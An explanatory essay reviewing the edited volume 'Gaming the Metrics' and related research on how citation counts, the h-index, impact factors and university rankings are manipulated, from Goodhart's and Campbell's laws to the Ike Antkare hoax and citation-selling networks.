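# Gaming the Metrics: the manipulation of citation counts, impact factors and rankings in academic research

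## The book, the metrics and the laws of Goodhart and Campbell

Research metrics are numbers that stand in for a judgment of scholarly work, such as a scientist's paper count, the citations those papers collect, or a university's place in a ranking. Universities, funders and ministries use them to decide on hiring, promotion and funding because numbers let them compare thousands of researchers whose papers they don't have time to read. Gaming a metric means raising the number without improving the work it stands for. It ranges from mild practices, like splitting one study into two papers, to outright fraud, with much in between.

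*Gaming the Metrics* (2020), edited by the historian of science Mario Biagioli and the anthropologist Alexandra Lippman, is a collection of 21 chapters in four parts. MIT Press published it and made it free to read. The first part, "Beyond and Before Metrics", has five chapters of history and theory. The second, "Collaborative Manipulations", has four chapters, on university rankings, "predatory" journals (which charge authors and review their work lightly or not at all), the pressure to publish, and drug companies' hidden role in medical papers. The third and longest part, "Interventions: Notes from the Field", has eight chapters. The last, "Mimicry for Parody or Profit", has four chapters on hoaxes, counterfeits and fake archives.

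Scholars who study science wrote most of the theory, while many of the firsthand accounts come from people directly involved. Ivan Oransky co-founded Retraction Watch, a website that reports on papers that journals have withdrawn. Boris Barbour and Brandon Stell run PubPeer, where scientists, mostly anonymous, critique published papers. Elizabeth Wager once chaired the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journal editors. One chapter carries the byline of a scientist who does not exist. These contributors know how fake reviews and planted citations work, but they mostly encountered cases that somebody had already noticed, so their chapters are a poor guide to how common the practices are.

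### What the numbers count

A citation is a reference in one paper to another. Citation counts are used to measure influence on the assumption that authors cite work they found useful. In peer review, an older test of quality, an editor sends a manuscript to other specialists, who advise on whether to publish it. Most of the metrics in the book are based on citations, and most of the journals that matter for those metrics use peer review, so a manipulator can target either the citations or the review process.

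The Journal Impact Factor is the number of citations a journal receives in one year to what it published in the previous two years, divided by the number of citable articles from those two years. A journal with 200 citable articles and 400 citations has an impact factor of 2.0. If the editor arranges for friendly authors to add 200 citations, it rises to 3.0. Two survey articles, each with a hundred references to the journal's recent issues, would be enough if they appeared in the right year. Small journals are the easiest to manipulate this way, because the same 200 citations would raise the impact factor of a journal with 2,000 citable articles by only 0.1.

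An author's h-index is the largest number h such that the author has h papers with at least h citations each. An author whose five papers have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 3 citations has an h-index of 4, because four papers have at least four citations but not all five have at least five. To reach 5, the author needs one more citation to the fourth paper and two more to the fifth. Those three citations raise the author's total by a tenth, from 30 to 33, but the h-index by a quarter. Three more citations to the most cited paper would leave the h-index at 4. Anyone who can look up the author's record can see which papers need the citations, and the author can supply them alone by citing those two papers in later work.

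University rankings combine several weighted indicators into a single ordered list. Depending on the ranking, these may include citations to the faculty's work, class sizes, graduation rates and the test scores of new students. Altmetrics, short for alternative metrics, are counts of downloads, shares and mentions online. They arrive within days, while citations take years, and they are easy to produce because a download, unlike a citation, doesn't require anyone to publish a paper.

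Of these metrics, the impact factor matters most to the editors' argument, because it describes a journal but committees have come to read it as the value of each article inside. In *Metrics and the New Ecologies of Academic Misconduct*, the book's introduction, Biagioli and Lippman point out that a new article has had no impact on the day it appears. On that day, the impact factor is only a forecast based on the record of earlier articles. Like an insurer's table of past deaths, it is useful for a population but nearly useless for predicting an individual case. Universities nonetheless paid for articles according to where they appeared, without requiring anyone to read them first. According to reports that the editors cite, Chinese universities paid their staff over $30,000 for an article in *Nature* or *Science*, and Melbourne Business School paid A$15,000 for each paper in a top-40 list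 of journals.

### Four versions of one warning

Biagioli and Lippman introduce Goodhart's law as the rule that gaming follows as soon as an indicator becomes a target, and add in a note that it is also called Campbell's law and the Lucas critique. Treating the three as equivalent is good enough for their purposes, but the original texts make different claims, and evidence for one does not always support the others.

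Charles Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England. In the early 1970s central banks had begun to set targets for the amount of money in the economy to control inflation. Each country chose, from several measures of that amount, the one that had so far tracked national income most closely. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom explained part of it, but Goodhart noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that July he remarked that a regularity observed in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart* traces the sentence to his paper on British monetary management, which the Reserve Bank of Australia printed with the other conference papers in 1976. The paper concerned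 a system of monetary control that Britain had adopted in 1971. Goodhart (1984), in a reprint of *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy".

In *Goodhart's law*, a first-person account that a banking blog reposted in 2018, Goodhart described the sentence as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He was surprised that people took it seriously. The sentence also makes a narrow claim, that two quantities used to move together and stopped doing so when someone tried to use one to control the other. It does not imply that anyone cheated or that banking got worse.

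The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) about the evaluation of social programmes, such as job training and compensatory schooling. He argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell spoke of "laws" in the plural, which fits because the sentence describes the corruption of both the indicator and the process it measures.

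Campbell's police example shows corruption of both a statistic and the justice system it measures. Some American police departments were judged by their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could raise it by not recording a complaint until they had solved the case. They could also raise it through plea bargaining. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, Campbell's source, believed that many of those confessions were false. In a school experiment in Texarkana, private contractors who were paid according to pupils' gains on a test taught the answers to items on that test. Campbell acknowledged that his evidence was "predominantly anecdotal". He also named indicators that seemed fairly resistant to corruption, including the census and the cost-of-living index, and wanted researchers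 to find out why.

Robert Lucas, an economist, published his critique in 1976, and he alone of the four worked from a formal model. Forecasters at the time estimated equations from past data and used them to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that such equations summarise people's decisions, that people decide in the light of the policy in force, and that a new policy will therefore change the equations. One of his cases was the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. Suppose that firms produce more than their normal amount only when prices rise faster than they expected. In simplified form, with k a positive constant:

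output = normal output + k × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

If inflation has long averaged 2 per cent and everyone expects 2, a year of 3 per cent brings extra output of k, and an economist who studies the record will find that higher inflation reliably comes with higher output. But if a government tries to exploit this by holding inflation at 5 per cent permanently, firms come to expect 5 per cent, the gap between actual and expected inflation falls to zero, and the extra output disappears. Although nobody has corrupted anything, the old equation is no longer a guide, because firms have responded sensibly to the new policy.

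Goodhart argued that his law contains the core of Lucas's point and is somewhat more general, because the people who set a target have motives too. They want to report success, and may ignore manipulation by others when they see it. This applies well to universities, where a dean whose institution climbs the rankings on its staff's citations has little reason to ask where the citations came from.

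The sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities. Her example was the upper-second-class degree, the "2.1". The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another. Strathern's version is easier to remember than Goodhart's and much stronger, because he described a tendency and hers allows no exceptions. It is also vaguer, since a number can fail to be a "good measure" in almost any way. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes that wider readings of the law may have made the term's meaning unclear, and that Campbell arguably has the better claim to priority. The dates support that claim, since Campbell presented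 a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974, fourteen months before Goodhart presented his in Sydney.

The differences are clear when a university promotes its staff by h-index. Goodhart's law predicts that the index will become worse at identifying influential researchers. Campbell's law adds that scholarship will suffer, for instance because authors fill their reference lists with papers that no reader needs. Lucas's point is that the university cannot predict the effects of its new rule from citation records that date from when promotion did not depend on them.

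Manipulation can also harm research without making a metric much less informative, or the reverse. If all authors padded their reference lists to the same degree and spread the extra citations in proportion to the old ones, the order of researchers would barely change and the metric would keep most of its information, but readers would have to sort through useless references. Citation trading among a few hundred people, by contrast, could make an h-index much less meaningful but hardly affect how everyone else does research. A study that finds manipulated citations therefore shows a problem with the indicator, but showing harm to research itself requires separate evidence.

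### Falsified content and post-production manipulation

The editors, Biagioli and Lippman, contrast their main claim about misconduct with the United States government's definition, which covers fabrication (inventing data), falsification (altering data or results) and plagiarism (presenting someone else's work as one's own). Each puts something false into the publication. Robert Slutsky, a San Diego cardiologist who at one point published an article every ten days, fits this definition because some of the experiments he reported never took place. Biagioli and Lippman argue that researchers now face pressure to "impact or perish" as well as the "publish or perish" pressure behind such cases.

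The editors use "post-production manipulation" to mean interfering with how a paper is reviewed, published, cited or ranked, as distinct from falsifying its contents. Their example is a sound paper that gets into a journal with a good impact factor because its author supplied fake peer reviews. The data are real and the author's own, and another laboratory could replicate the result, but the author obtained the publication and the credit for it by deceit. The editors also include citation rings, in which authors or journals cite one another to raise their counts, and breaking into journal databases to add a name to an accepted paper's author list. They call these "bureaucratic crimes", in contrast to "epistemic" ones, meaning offences against knowledge.

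They say that these are not lesser offences. A researcher who improves a curriculum vitae by such means can win a job or a grant over a competitor who played fair, which in their view comes close to the ordinary legal meaning of fraud. They also don't want simply to stretch the old definition to fit, because every new metric brings new ways to manipulate it and they doubt that any fixed list of offences would last. These offences are also detected differently. A careful referee can sometimes spot invented data in a manuscript, but no one can tell from reading a manuscript that its author also refereed it. An investigator needs the journal's records to find that out: the wording of reviews, how quickly they came back, and who reviews and cites whom. Publishers hold most of those records and are often reluctant to open them.

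The two kinds of offence differ in where the falsehood is and who relies on it. Both can involve false statements, since a fake review is one made to an editor instead of a reader. The book's editors accept that one paper can involve both kinds of offence.

Biagioli and Lippman also distinguish between adjusting to a metric and creating the evidence that it counts. *U.S. News & World Report*, which publishes the best-known ranking of American colleges, gives credit for small classes, and some universities cap classes at nineteen students to meet its definition. They regard this as the kind of gaming that Goodhart's law predicts. In their view, a journal editor who arranges 200 citations has done something different, because the editor has manufactured the evidence rather than just tweaked it.

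This second contrast is the weaker of the two, because a university also created the class of nineteen for the sake of a ranking. But the class really is small, which is what the magazine set out to count, whereas an arranged citation does not show that anyone found a paper useful. Many cases fall between these two, such as a slightly relevant reference to a friend's paper that could have been left out. Goodhart's own wording covers the whole range, since a statistical relationship can collapse when people adjust honestly as well as when they commit fraud.

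The editors go beyond Goodhart in arguing that metrics do more than provide a motive for post-production manipulation, which they say would not have arisen without evaluation by numbers. This is close to true by definition for citation rings, because people would have no reason to trade citations if nobody counted them. It is harder to accept for fake peer review, because publication in a respected journal was worth cheating for long before journals had impact factors.

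## How the contributors revise Goodhart's law

Biagioli and Lippman describe the manipulation of citations as a recent development. In "Gaming Metrics Before the Game", chapter 1 of their book, the historian Alex Csiszar shows that several people predicted it in the 1960s and 1970s, before citation counts had much influence on careers. His main evidence is the correspondence between the sociologist Robert Merton and Eugene Garfield, whose company published the Science Citation Index, a database of which papers cite which.

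### Merton's warning to Garfield

In June 1974 Merton convened a conference at Stanford on measuring science. The US National Science Foundation had recently issued its first volume of statistics on American research, and Merton wanted the participants to discuss how people would respond to such numbers. The danger he saw was goal displacement, his 1940 term for a means, such as a performance measure, becoming an end in itself. That August, almost a year before Goodhart spoke in Sydney, he wrote to Garfield that when an organisation rewards people by an indicator, they tend to manipulate it until it no longer indicates what it once did. He expected some scientists to work out "citation-arrangements in their own little specialties".

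Garfield replied that if this happened over the next ten or twenty years, his company would have to abandon the index as an indicator of quality. He didn't think it likely, and suggested that journal editors could learn to spot self-serving citations. Merton wrote in September to reassure him. He said some local misconduct was certain, but science as a whole would change only if citation counts came to play a massive part in appointments, promotions, grants and awards, which he thought was "not in the cards."

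Merton described the mechanism correctly, but his forecast was wrong. By 1981 Garfield's company was planning an online service that would let administrators measure individuals and institutions by their citations. Merton, who sat on the company's board and supported it in public, told Garfield privately that he would bear some responsibility for the misuse that followed.

Csiszar concludes that it is a mistake to treat gaming as an unintended consequence that earlier observers could not have foreseen. Warnings appeared in print as well as in private letters. In 1967, the mathematician Kenneth May wrote in *Science* that authors would cite their friends more, a friend being "someone who cites in return". Alex Comfort, writing in *Nature* in 1970, compared journal rankings to pop charts and imagined commercial lobbying to raise a scientist's rating.

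Csiszar also questions the order of events in Goodhart's law, in which a useful measure becomes a target. He suspects that in science, a measure more commonly comes into wide use only once it is a target. The impact factor fits this pattern well. Garfield published his first ranking of journals in 1972, and for two decades the impact factor was mostly a tool for librarians deciding what to buy. *The Leiden Manifesto* (Hicks, Wouters and colleagues, 2015) reports that interest in it grew steadily after 1995, about when evaluators began applying it to researchers.

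Csiszar bases his law on only one metric, which is weak support, and he offers it only as a suspicion. But it exposes an assumption in the popular version of Goodhart's law, that the measure was good before people were rewarded for scoring well on it. Goodhart's central bankers had records of how money and income had moved together before anyone set a target. Hardly anyone had tested whether the impact factor was a good guide to a researcher's quality before committees started using it that way, so there is little evidence unaffected by rewards to judge how much it has deteriorated.

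Csiszar also criticises Merton's framework. Merton thought goal displacement affected science as it affected any bureaucracy that counts and rewards, which assumes that science, like a firm, has agreed goals to displace. Csiszar objects that people in a democracy disagree about what science is for, and that choosing a metric is partly a political choice among competing purposes. Sociologists still often compare science with other organisations. Julien Larrègue's review of the book in the *European Journal of Sociology*, *How Serious a Game Science Really Is* (2021), cites research on numerical targets in the French police, click counts at news websites and management reform in hospitals.

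### The impact factor as money, the paper as an accounting unit

Csiszar explains how metrics spread, but not why the impact factor has survived so much criticism. The editors argue that it survives because it works as a currency. A journal's impact factor gives each article it publishes a value before anyone has cited it, much as a mint stamps a face value on a coin. Authors can then exchange articles for jobs, and universities can exchange their staff's articles for higher rankings, which bring in students and donations, without anyone needing to know how the impact factor was calculated.

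In *Fraud by Numbers*, Biagioli (2020) gives the example of *Nature*, whose impact factor implies that an article there will collect about 43 citations in two years. If an article gets only a handful, its author may already have tenure by then, and the department has listed the article in its letter to donors. The shortfall harms only the journal, and only if many of its articles do equally badly. Biagioli estimates that the impact factor saves authors five to eight years of waiting for citations, which helps to explain why junior researchers support it. New journals still have to wait for citations. Their short record gives them a low impact factor, so good manuscripts go elsewhere, and Biagioli thinks some journals may agree to cite one another to escape this problem.

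The contributors add to Goodhart's law the point that a metric can fail as a measure and still stay in wide use as a means of exchange. A central bank has a reason to drop a measure that no longer tracks national income, but people who doubt a currency go on accepting it as long as everyone else does.

The analogy has limits. Authors can use an article to get a job and use it again for a promotion. The currency's value also varies by field. Hicks and colleagues point out that the top journals have impact factors of around 3 in mathematics and around 30 in cell biology. The editors go too far when they write that the impact factor has nothing to do with evaluating the particular article, because an article in a selective journal has passed that journal's review. Paul Wouters, who studies the measurement of science, notes in chapter 4 that biomedical researchers may read a high impact factor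 as a sign that a journal turns many submissions away. He also doubts that committees have stopped reading.

Yves Gingras, a historian and sociologist of science, argues in chapter 2 that the scientific paper was a unit of knowledge for three centuries, but that evaluators have since turned it into a unit of accounting, which they can count without judging its content. Under the older system, scientists published a finding, colleagues who judged it sound gave them recognition, and recognition brought the posts and grants that paid for more research. Gingras attributes the change to a "perfect storm" of online publishing, the concentration of journals in a few profit-seeking firms, and evaluation by numbers.

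His most telling evidence is that databases changed which authors they record. The Science Citation Index at first recorded only a paper's first author, which was all a reader needed to find the paper. Databases now record every author because evaluators want to credit each of them. Publishers adapted too. The company that owns *Nature* has launched more than thirty journals with *Nature* in the title since 2000. In 2014 it began to rank institutions by their papers in 68 "high-quality" journals, 17 of which were its own.

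Csiszar names Gingras among the critics who imagine that scientists once worked purely for knowledge. That is only partly fair, because competition for credit also drives the older system Gingras describes. He contrasts colleagues who judged a paper's content with administrators who count papers. But the change began earlier than he suggests. In 1969, well before the impact factor affected careers, Merton was already complaining that scientists published for the sake of publishing. Gingras also does not try to separate the effects of his three causes, so his chapter cannot show how much of the change came from metrics.

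### Griesemer's argument for hacking the metrics

James Griesemer, a philosopher of science, draws the book's most radical conclusion in chapter 5, *Taking Goodhart's Law Meta*. He argues that turning a metric into a standard reverses cause and effect. Before anyone sets a standard, researchers' work leads to papers and citations, which a metric records. Once a university makes the metric a standard, researchers start with the score they need and choose activities that will produce it. Research becomes a by-product of pursuing a score, and the metric measures how well researchers comply with the standard.

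Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, describes a clear example in chapter 3. In 2014 British universities submitted 6,975 case studies to the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of university research, to show that their work had benefited people outside academia. British funders also often require applicants to state a project's expected impact, so impact, once a result of research, now helps to determine which research gets done.

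If Griesemer is right about the reversal, gaming is the normal way to work under a standard. He therefore distinguishes "mis"-conduct, which looks wrong only by the norms of the old system, from bad conduct, which is a cynical attempt to get a better evaluation than one's work deserves. He thinks moral outrage about "mis"-conduct misses the point. His view is persuasive for an author who splits one study into two papers, but much less so for one who invents a referee, since that deceives an editor under any system.

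He then argues that a metric used as a standard has to be both secret and public. It stays valid only if the people it measures don't know about it, because otherwise they adjust to it. But it would be unfair to judge assistant professors by requirements nobody has told them about.

Griesemer argues that the usual remedy for gaming, a basket of several metrics, works only while the basket is too complicated to understand or a company keeps the formula secret. Academics are clever and solve puzzles for a living, so they will work out the formula. The evaluators will then change the basket, and the arms race will continue.

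Griesemer proposes an experiment in which researchers manipulate metrics publicly. They would found a set of journals called PuLP, for Public Library of Philosophy, that published serious studies of metrics and also manipulated metrics openly. A paper might have five hundred authors. PuLP articles would cite one another as often as needed to produce the desired impact factor, and contributors would submit CVs listing dozens of publications a month. His model is Ike Antkare, a fictional scientist whose machine-written papers gave him a high h-index. Griesemer wants an experiment because interviews and comparisons between fields or countries leave too many other explanations open. He hopes the results would persuade policymakers to stop looking for a metric that no one can game.

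PuLP could show that a group of volunteers can set a journal's impact factor wherever they like, which is worth demonstrating, although arithmetic already shows it. The experiment would be much less informative about Griesemer's own question, how standards change researchers' daily work, because participants manipulating metrics on purpose and in public would have little in common with an anxious postdoc choosing a project. The plan also depends on the companies that compile citation data, which already exclude journals for excessive self-citation and could easily exclude one that announced its intentions.

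### When a public metric fails

The dilemma about secrecy assumes that anyone who knows how a metric works can raise it without doing the work. The classification by Manheim and Garrabrant helps to show when that is true. They distinguish four ways in which selecting or rewarding people by a measure can separate it from the goal:

- **Regressional:** the measure contains chance errors, so the people with the highest scores were partly lucky.
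- **Extremal:** a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. More papers may generally mean more work, but not at Slutsky's rate of one every ten days.
- **Causal:** the authority itself changes the measure without changing the goal, as a ministry would if it paid journals to accept more of its scientists' papers.
- **Adversarial:** other people, with goals of their own, act on the measure.

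Regressional error is unavoidable but mild. Suppose a score is the sum of quality and luck, which are both normally distributed and have the same variance. A researcher who scores two points above average is, on average, one point above average in quality. The score exaggerates the difference in quality, but a committee that picks the top scorers still does better than one that picks at random.

The adversarial type includes the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India. The British offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, people who want the reward find a cause of the measure that the authority overlooked, and manipulate that cause instead of working toward the goal. Members of a citation ring do the same when they agree to cite one another.

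The editors set arranged citations apart from ordinary gaming, but in this classification such citations are a standard adversarial case, since the cobra breeders also manufactured their evidence. The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* accepts the adversarial type as a good category but calls it extremely broad compared with the others. The editors' distinction still matters for deciding whom to punish and what evidence to look for.

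The cobra model also suggests an answer to Griesemer, because it depends on how cheaply people can change the overlooked cause. Let a researcher's score be G + Y, where G is real quality and Y is padding, and let each point of score be worth r. Suppose that quality costs aG²/2 in effort and padding costs bY²/2, so that each further point is harder to get than the last. A researcher who keeps going until the next point costs as much as it earns will choose

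G = r/a and Y = r/b,

and padding will make up a/(a + b) of the score. If padding is as cheap as quality, half the score is padding. If it costs ten times as much, the share is one eleventh, even though everyone knows the formula. The ranking goes wrong only when some can pad more cheaply than others, because they edit a journal, say, or have fewer scruples.

How widely the padding varies also matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse a measure that equals the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is very weak. If it follows a power law, so that enormous values are rare but not negligible, and its tail is thicker than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. The paper treats discrepancies as random rather than chosen, but its result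 suggests that if a few authors can collect fake citations by the thousand, the very top of a ranking may be its least trustworthy part.

A public metric can therefore still work if it is hard to fake. Citation counts are easy to fake because adding references takes almost no effort. But making a metric hard to fake only protects the accuracy of the count. In the 1990s Australia funded university research by a formula based largely on the number of papers, and by 2000 a paper in a refereed journal was worth A$800. Hicks and colleagues report that Australian researchers published more papers, but in less-cited journals. The papers were genuine and the count was accurate, but it was no longer a good guide to quality, as Goodhart's law predicts.

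### The case for repair

Most specialists in research metrics want to repair evaluation rather than sabotage it. Hicks and colleagues, including Wouters, set out ten principles for doing so in *Nature* in April 2015. Under these principles, numbers should support expert judgment rather than replace it. Evaluators should keep their data and methods open and simple, let researchers check the data about them, allow for differences between fields, and revise indicators regularly. They should also use several indicators, because a single one invites gaming and goal displacement.

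These authors accept much of Griesemer's diagnosis but disagree with him about openness and baskets of metrics. They add that openness lets people correct a metric, a benefit his dilemma leaves out. In 2010, for example, a public debate about an indicator from Leiden University's centre for science studies led to a change in how it was calculated. People cannot correct a secret metric this way, so secrecy harms accuracy as well as fairness.

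Whether a basket of indicators does more than delay gaming depends on which indicators it contains. It offers more protection if people would have to fake each one separately. A citation ring can raise an author's total citations, h-index and the impact factor of a journal all at once, so a basket of those three offers little protection. The formula also matters. Hicks and colleagues recommend indicators based on percentiles, such as the share of a university's papers among the most cited tenth in their field. One very highly cited paper can lift a university from the middle to the top of a ranking by average citations, but it barely changes the university's place in a ranking by percentiles. Percentiles therefore limit the extreme values that worried El-Mhamdi and Hoang, though a ring could still push many papers just into the top tenth.

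*The Metric Tide* (2015), an independent review that James Wilsdon chaired for England's higher education funding council, reached similar conclusions that July. It recommended five principles: robust data, humility about what numbers can replace, transparency, a diversity of indicators, and attention to the effects of the indicators themselves. In *The metric tide is rising*, Wilsdon (2015) called peer review the "least worst" form of academic governance and wanted it to remain the main basis of assessment. The British Academy's *Metrics 'cannot replace peer review' in the next REF* (2015) reported the review's finding that no set of numbers was likely to capture the nuanced judgments of the national assessment.

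Critics doubted that universities would follow such advice. *Can metrics be used responsibly* (2015), a post on the academic blog The Disorder of Things, stressed that the recommendation was only that those who use metrics should do so responsibly, not that anyone should use them. Its main objection was that structural conditions push against responsible use. The currency argument gives this objection some force, because even if a department ignores impact factors, its young researchers still have to look for jobs at departments that don't.

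Wouters helped to write both documents, but in his chapter he calls such principles only a first step. Agreement between citations and peer review is stronger evidence than either alone only if the two are independent, and he gives several reasons to think that they are not. The researchers who review one another's papers often also cite them. Authors know that their reference lists affect other people's careers. Members of evaluation panels can easily look up citation scores before they meet, even when the rules discourage it.

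Wouters's argument makes statistical comparisons between citation metrics and peer review harder to interpret. Most studies of earlier British assessments found correlations of about 0.7 between the two, while *The Metric Tide* found only 0.2 to 0.4. A high correlation could mean that both methods detect quality or that reviewers had seen the citation counts, and a low one doesn't show which method is wrong. Wouters refuses to treat peer review as the final authority, because it can favour established networks, discriminate against women and minorities, and reject work too original for its reviewers to recognise.

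He proposes "contextualized judgment" instead. Evaluators would interpret both expert opinions and numbers in the setting they come from, and would ask how an evaluation will affect the creation of knowledge and who controls the research agenda. These are better questions than whether to trust people or numbers, and they suit the assessment of a laboratory or a programme. They are less useful to a committee with two hundred applicants for one post, the situation that first made metrics attractive.

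Expert judgment does not end gaming either. Panels of evaluators read and graded the British case studies of 2014, which were written narratives. For evidence, academics at the London School of Economics, including Power, phoned or emailed people they had advised and asked for letters confirming that the research had influenced them. The evaluators found such letters hard to assess and had little time to check the sources behind them.

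## Experiments and documented cases of moving the numbers

Griesemer's idea of manipulating metrics in public had already worked on a small scale. In 2010 Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, invented a colleague named Ike Antkare ("I can't care") and set out to make him one of the world's most cited scientists. Labbé explains how he did it in chapter 14, which he wrote under Antkare's name.

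### Ike Antkare and his successors

Labbé used SCIgen, a program that three MIT graduate students wrote in 2005 to test conferences they suspected of accepting anything. It builds computer science papers from hand-written templates, fills the gaps with random jargon, and adds graphs and references. Labbé modified it to produce 100 articles, each of which cited all 100, including itself. At the time, Google Scholar, the free search engine for academic work, only listed a document if it cited something already listed. So Labbé generated one more document, Antkare's doctoral thesis, which cited real papers that Google Scholar already listed. He made all 100 articles cite the thesis and put links to the 101 files on a university web page for Google's software to find.

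In theory this gives Antkare an h-index of 100, because the 100 articles and the thesis each have 100 citations, one from every article in the set. If Google Scholar ignored the articles' references to themselves, each article would have 99 citations and only the thesis would have 100, so the h-index would be 99.

Antkare's actual h-index started at 94. In September 2010 that made him the 21st most cited scientist on Scholarometer, an Indiana University tool that uses Google Scholar's data. Freud was first with 183, and Einstein was 36th. On a version of the index that favours papers with a single author, Antkare came sixth, ahead of everyone else in computer science. His h-index later rose above 100, more than the 101 files could produce by themselves, so Google Scholar must have counted some citations twice or found others elsewhere. The index then fell to 32 and finally to 0, presumably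 because Google removed the files, though Labbé doesn't say so.

No editor or referee had accepted any of these papers, and nobody needed to read them. An invented author can't use citations to get a job, but the method also works for real researchers. In 2012 Emilio Delgado López-Cózar and two colleagues in Spain ran a similar experiment with fake documents that cited their own real publications. Their h-indexes went up, and so did Google Scholar's citation scores for the journals that had published the cited papers. Researchers who inflate their own citation counts therefore also help the journals they publish in. Labbé infers that their laboratories and universities benefit too, which gives an employer little reason to object.

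The weakness was still there more than a decade later. Woelert (2026), in *Why Citations Are Moribund*, recalls that in 2024 Reese Richardson created a Google Scholar profile for his cat, Larry, and raised the cat's h-index to 11, which requires at least 121 citations.

Evaluators can make manipulation harder by using only Web of Science or Scopus, which select the journals and conferences they cover, but Labbé found SCIgen papers there as well. One 2009 conference covered by both databases had published four among its 150 papers. Some of the conferences that accepted SCIgen papers claimed acceptance rates as low as 28 per cent. The publisher Springer and the engineers' association IEEE eventually withdrew more than 120 papers. The journalist Shuyang Chen found that the authors were mainly trying to meet publication targets set by the Chinese government.

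By contrast, nobody had reported a SCIgen paper on arXiv, a repository that posts papers without peer review but screens them automatically by the frequency of common words. Some may have gone unnoticed, but this simple check seems to have caught the kind of nonsense that conference referees had accepted, perhaps without reading it.

### Citations for sale

Labbé and the Spanish team made their own fake citations, but researchers can also buy them. In 2025 Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues reported in *Scientific Reports* that they had bought citations for an invented author. In *Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (2026), Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues credit them with showing that such services can effectively manipulate Google Scholar metrics.

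Erdoğan and colleagues at Maastricht University studied the sellers. One member of the team had found a paper on Google Scholar that falsely listed them as an author. The other listed authors did not exist at their stated institutions, and the text looked coherent but made no sense. The team traced the paper to an account on ResearchGate, a social network where researchers can post papers without review, and then found four similar accounts. Together the five accounts had uploaded 2,988 papers.

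The team estimates that about 1,000 of these papers served to boost citations. The others seem to have made the accounts look credible. They included genuine papers, some of them years old, that the accounts had apparently re-uploaded to claim co-authorship. Since 2022 the accounts had also been posting several papers a month, many of which seemed to be written by large language models.

The clearest sign of manipulation was that papers by supposedly different authors had identical reference lists. The team found 240 groups of such papers. These groups accounted for 224 of one researcher's 436 citations on ResearchGate and 22 of another's 27. The team ran the same search on almost 35,000 high-energy physics papers and found 309 groups, or about 9 per 1,000 papers, compared with 80 per 1,000 on ResearchGate. The physics figure is probably too high, because the data leave out references to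 papers outside the collection, which can make different lists look the same.

The ResearchGate figure may be too high for a similar reason. The team could collect only about a quarter of the references, and two lists that match in that quarter may differ in the rest. But chance matches would not easily explain why half of one person's citations came from such groups.

These findings don't prove that any particular researcher bought citations. Sellers may add other people's papers to a list to make it look natural, and the team warns that appearing in a group is not evidence of involvement.

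### Invented editors

Burkhard Morgenstern, a mathematician who analyses biological sequences, tested another sign of quality, a journal's editorial board. In 2012 the OMICS Publishing Group invited him, in an unsolicited email, to join the board of its *Molecular Biology Journal*, although he had never worked in molecular biology. He replied as "Dr Peter Uhnemann", a character from a German satirical magazine, with a CV that placed him at a university named after a Disney inventor. The journal accepted Uhnemann within a day. Someone corrected "he/she" to "he" throughout his biography without noticing that the rest was nonsense.

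In chapter 15 Morgenstern says that at least ten other journals took Uhnemann on. Several also accepted "Dr Hoss Cartwright", a cowboy from the television series *Bonanza*, whose CV listed his job as "senior cattle manager". One was the *Journal of Primatology*, whose editor-in-chief, Joseph Erwin, was a real scientist. Erwin resigned when he found out.

Morgenstern had not meant the hoax to test any metric, but after a biologist's blog publicised it, so many people visited the *Molecular Biology Journal* website that the site broke down. Altmetrics count this sort of attention, and a visit count is the same whether people come out of interest or ridicule.

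### Two ways to raise an impact factor

The impact factor of the *Journal of Biomolecular Structure and Dynamics* rose from 1.1 to 5.0 between 2009 and 2010. That increase requires 390 more citations for every 100 citable articles. Thomson Reuters, which then published the impact factors, asked the journal to explain. The editor-in-chief said that the journal had published a controversial paper that drew many responses, and that it had begun to encourage authors to explain how their work related to its earlier articles. Biagioli and Lippman repeat this explanation from reports by the journalist Richard Van Noorden.

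Both explanations are plausible, and neither implies that the journal had become nearly five times better. A critic who cites a paper to refute it raises the impact factor as much as an admirer does. The new policy gave authors a reason to cite the journal whether or not their papers needed the references, and authors find it difficult to refuse a polite request from the person who decides whether to publish their manuscript. This makes the policy hard to distinguish from coercive citation, in which editors or reviewers press authors to add unnecessary references.

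Thomson Reuters was not convinced, and left the journal out of its annual list of impact factors. Such exclusions rose from 9 journals in 2007 to 38 in 2013. Some critics wanted more exclusions, because the company's own statistics showed that 140 journals had supplied over 70 per cent of their own citations in the previous two years. A high share doesn't prove manipulation, because a journal may be the main outlet for a small field. Self-citation is at least easy for the company to see in its own data.

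Citations from other journals are harder to judge than self-citations. In 2009 the editors of eight Brazilian journals agreed to publish articles with hundreds of references to one another's papers. An editor who wants 210 extra citations can get 30 from each of seven partners, and none count as self-citations. The scheme worked until 2013, when Thomson Reuters introduced an algorithm to detect sudden bursts of citations from one journal to another. The company suspended fourteen journals, including four of the eight Brazilian ones.

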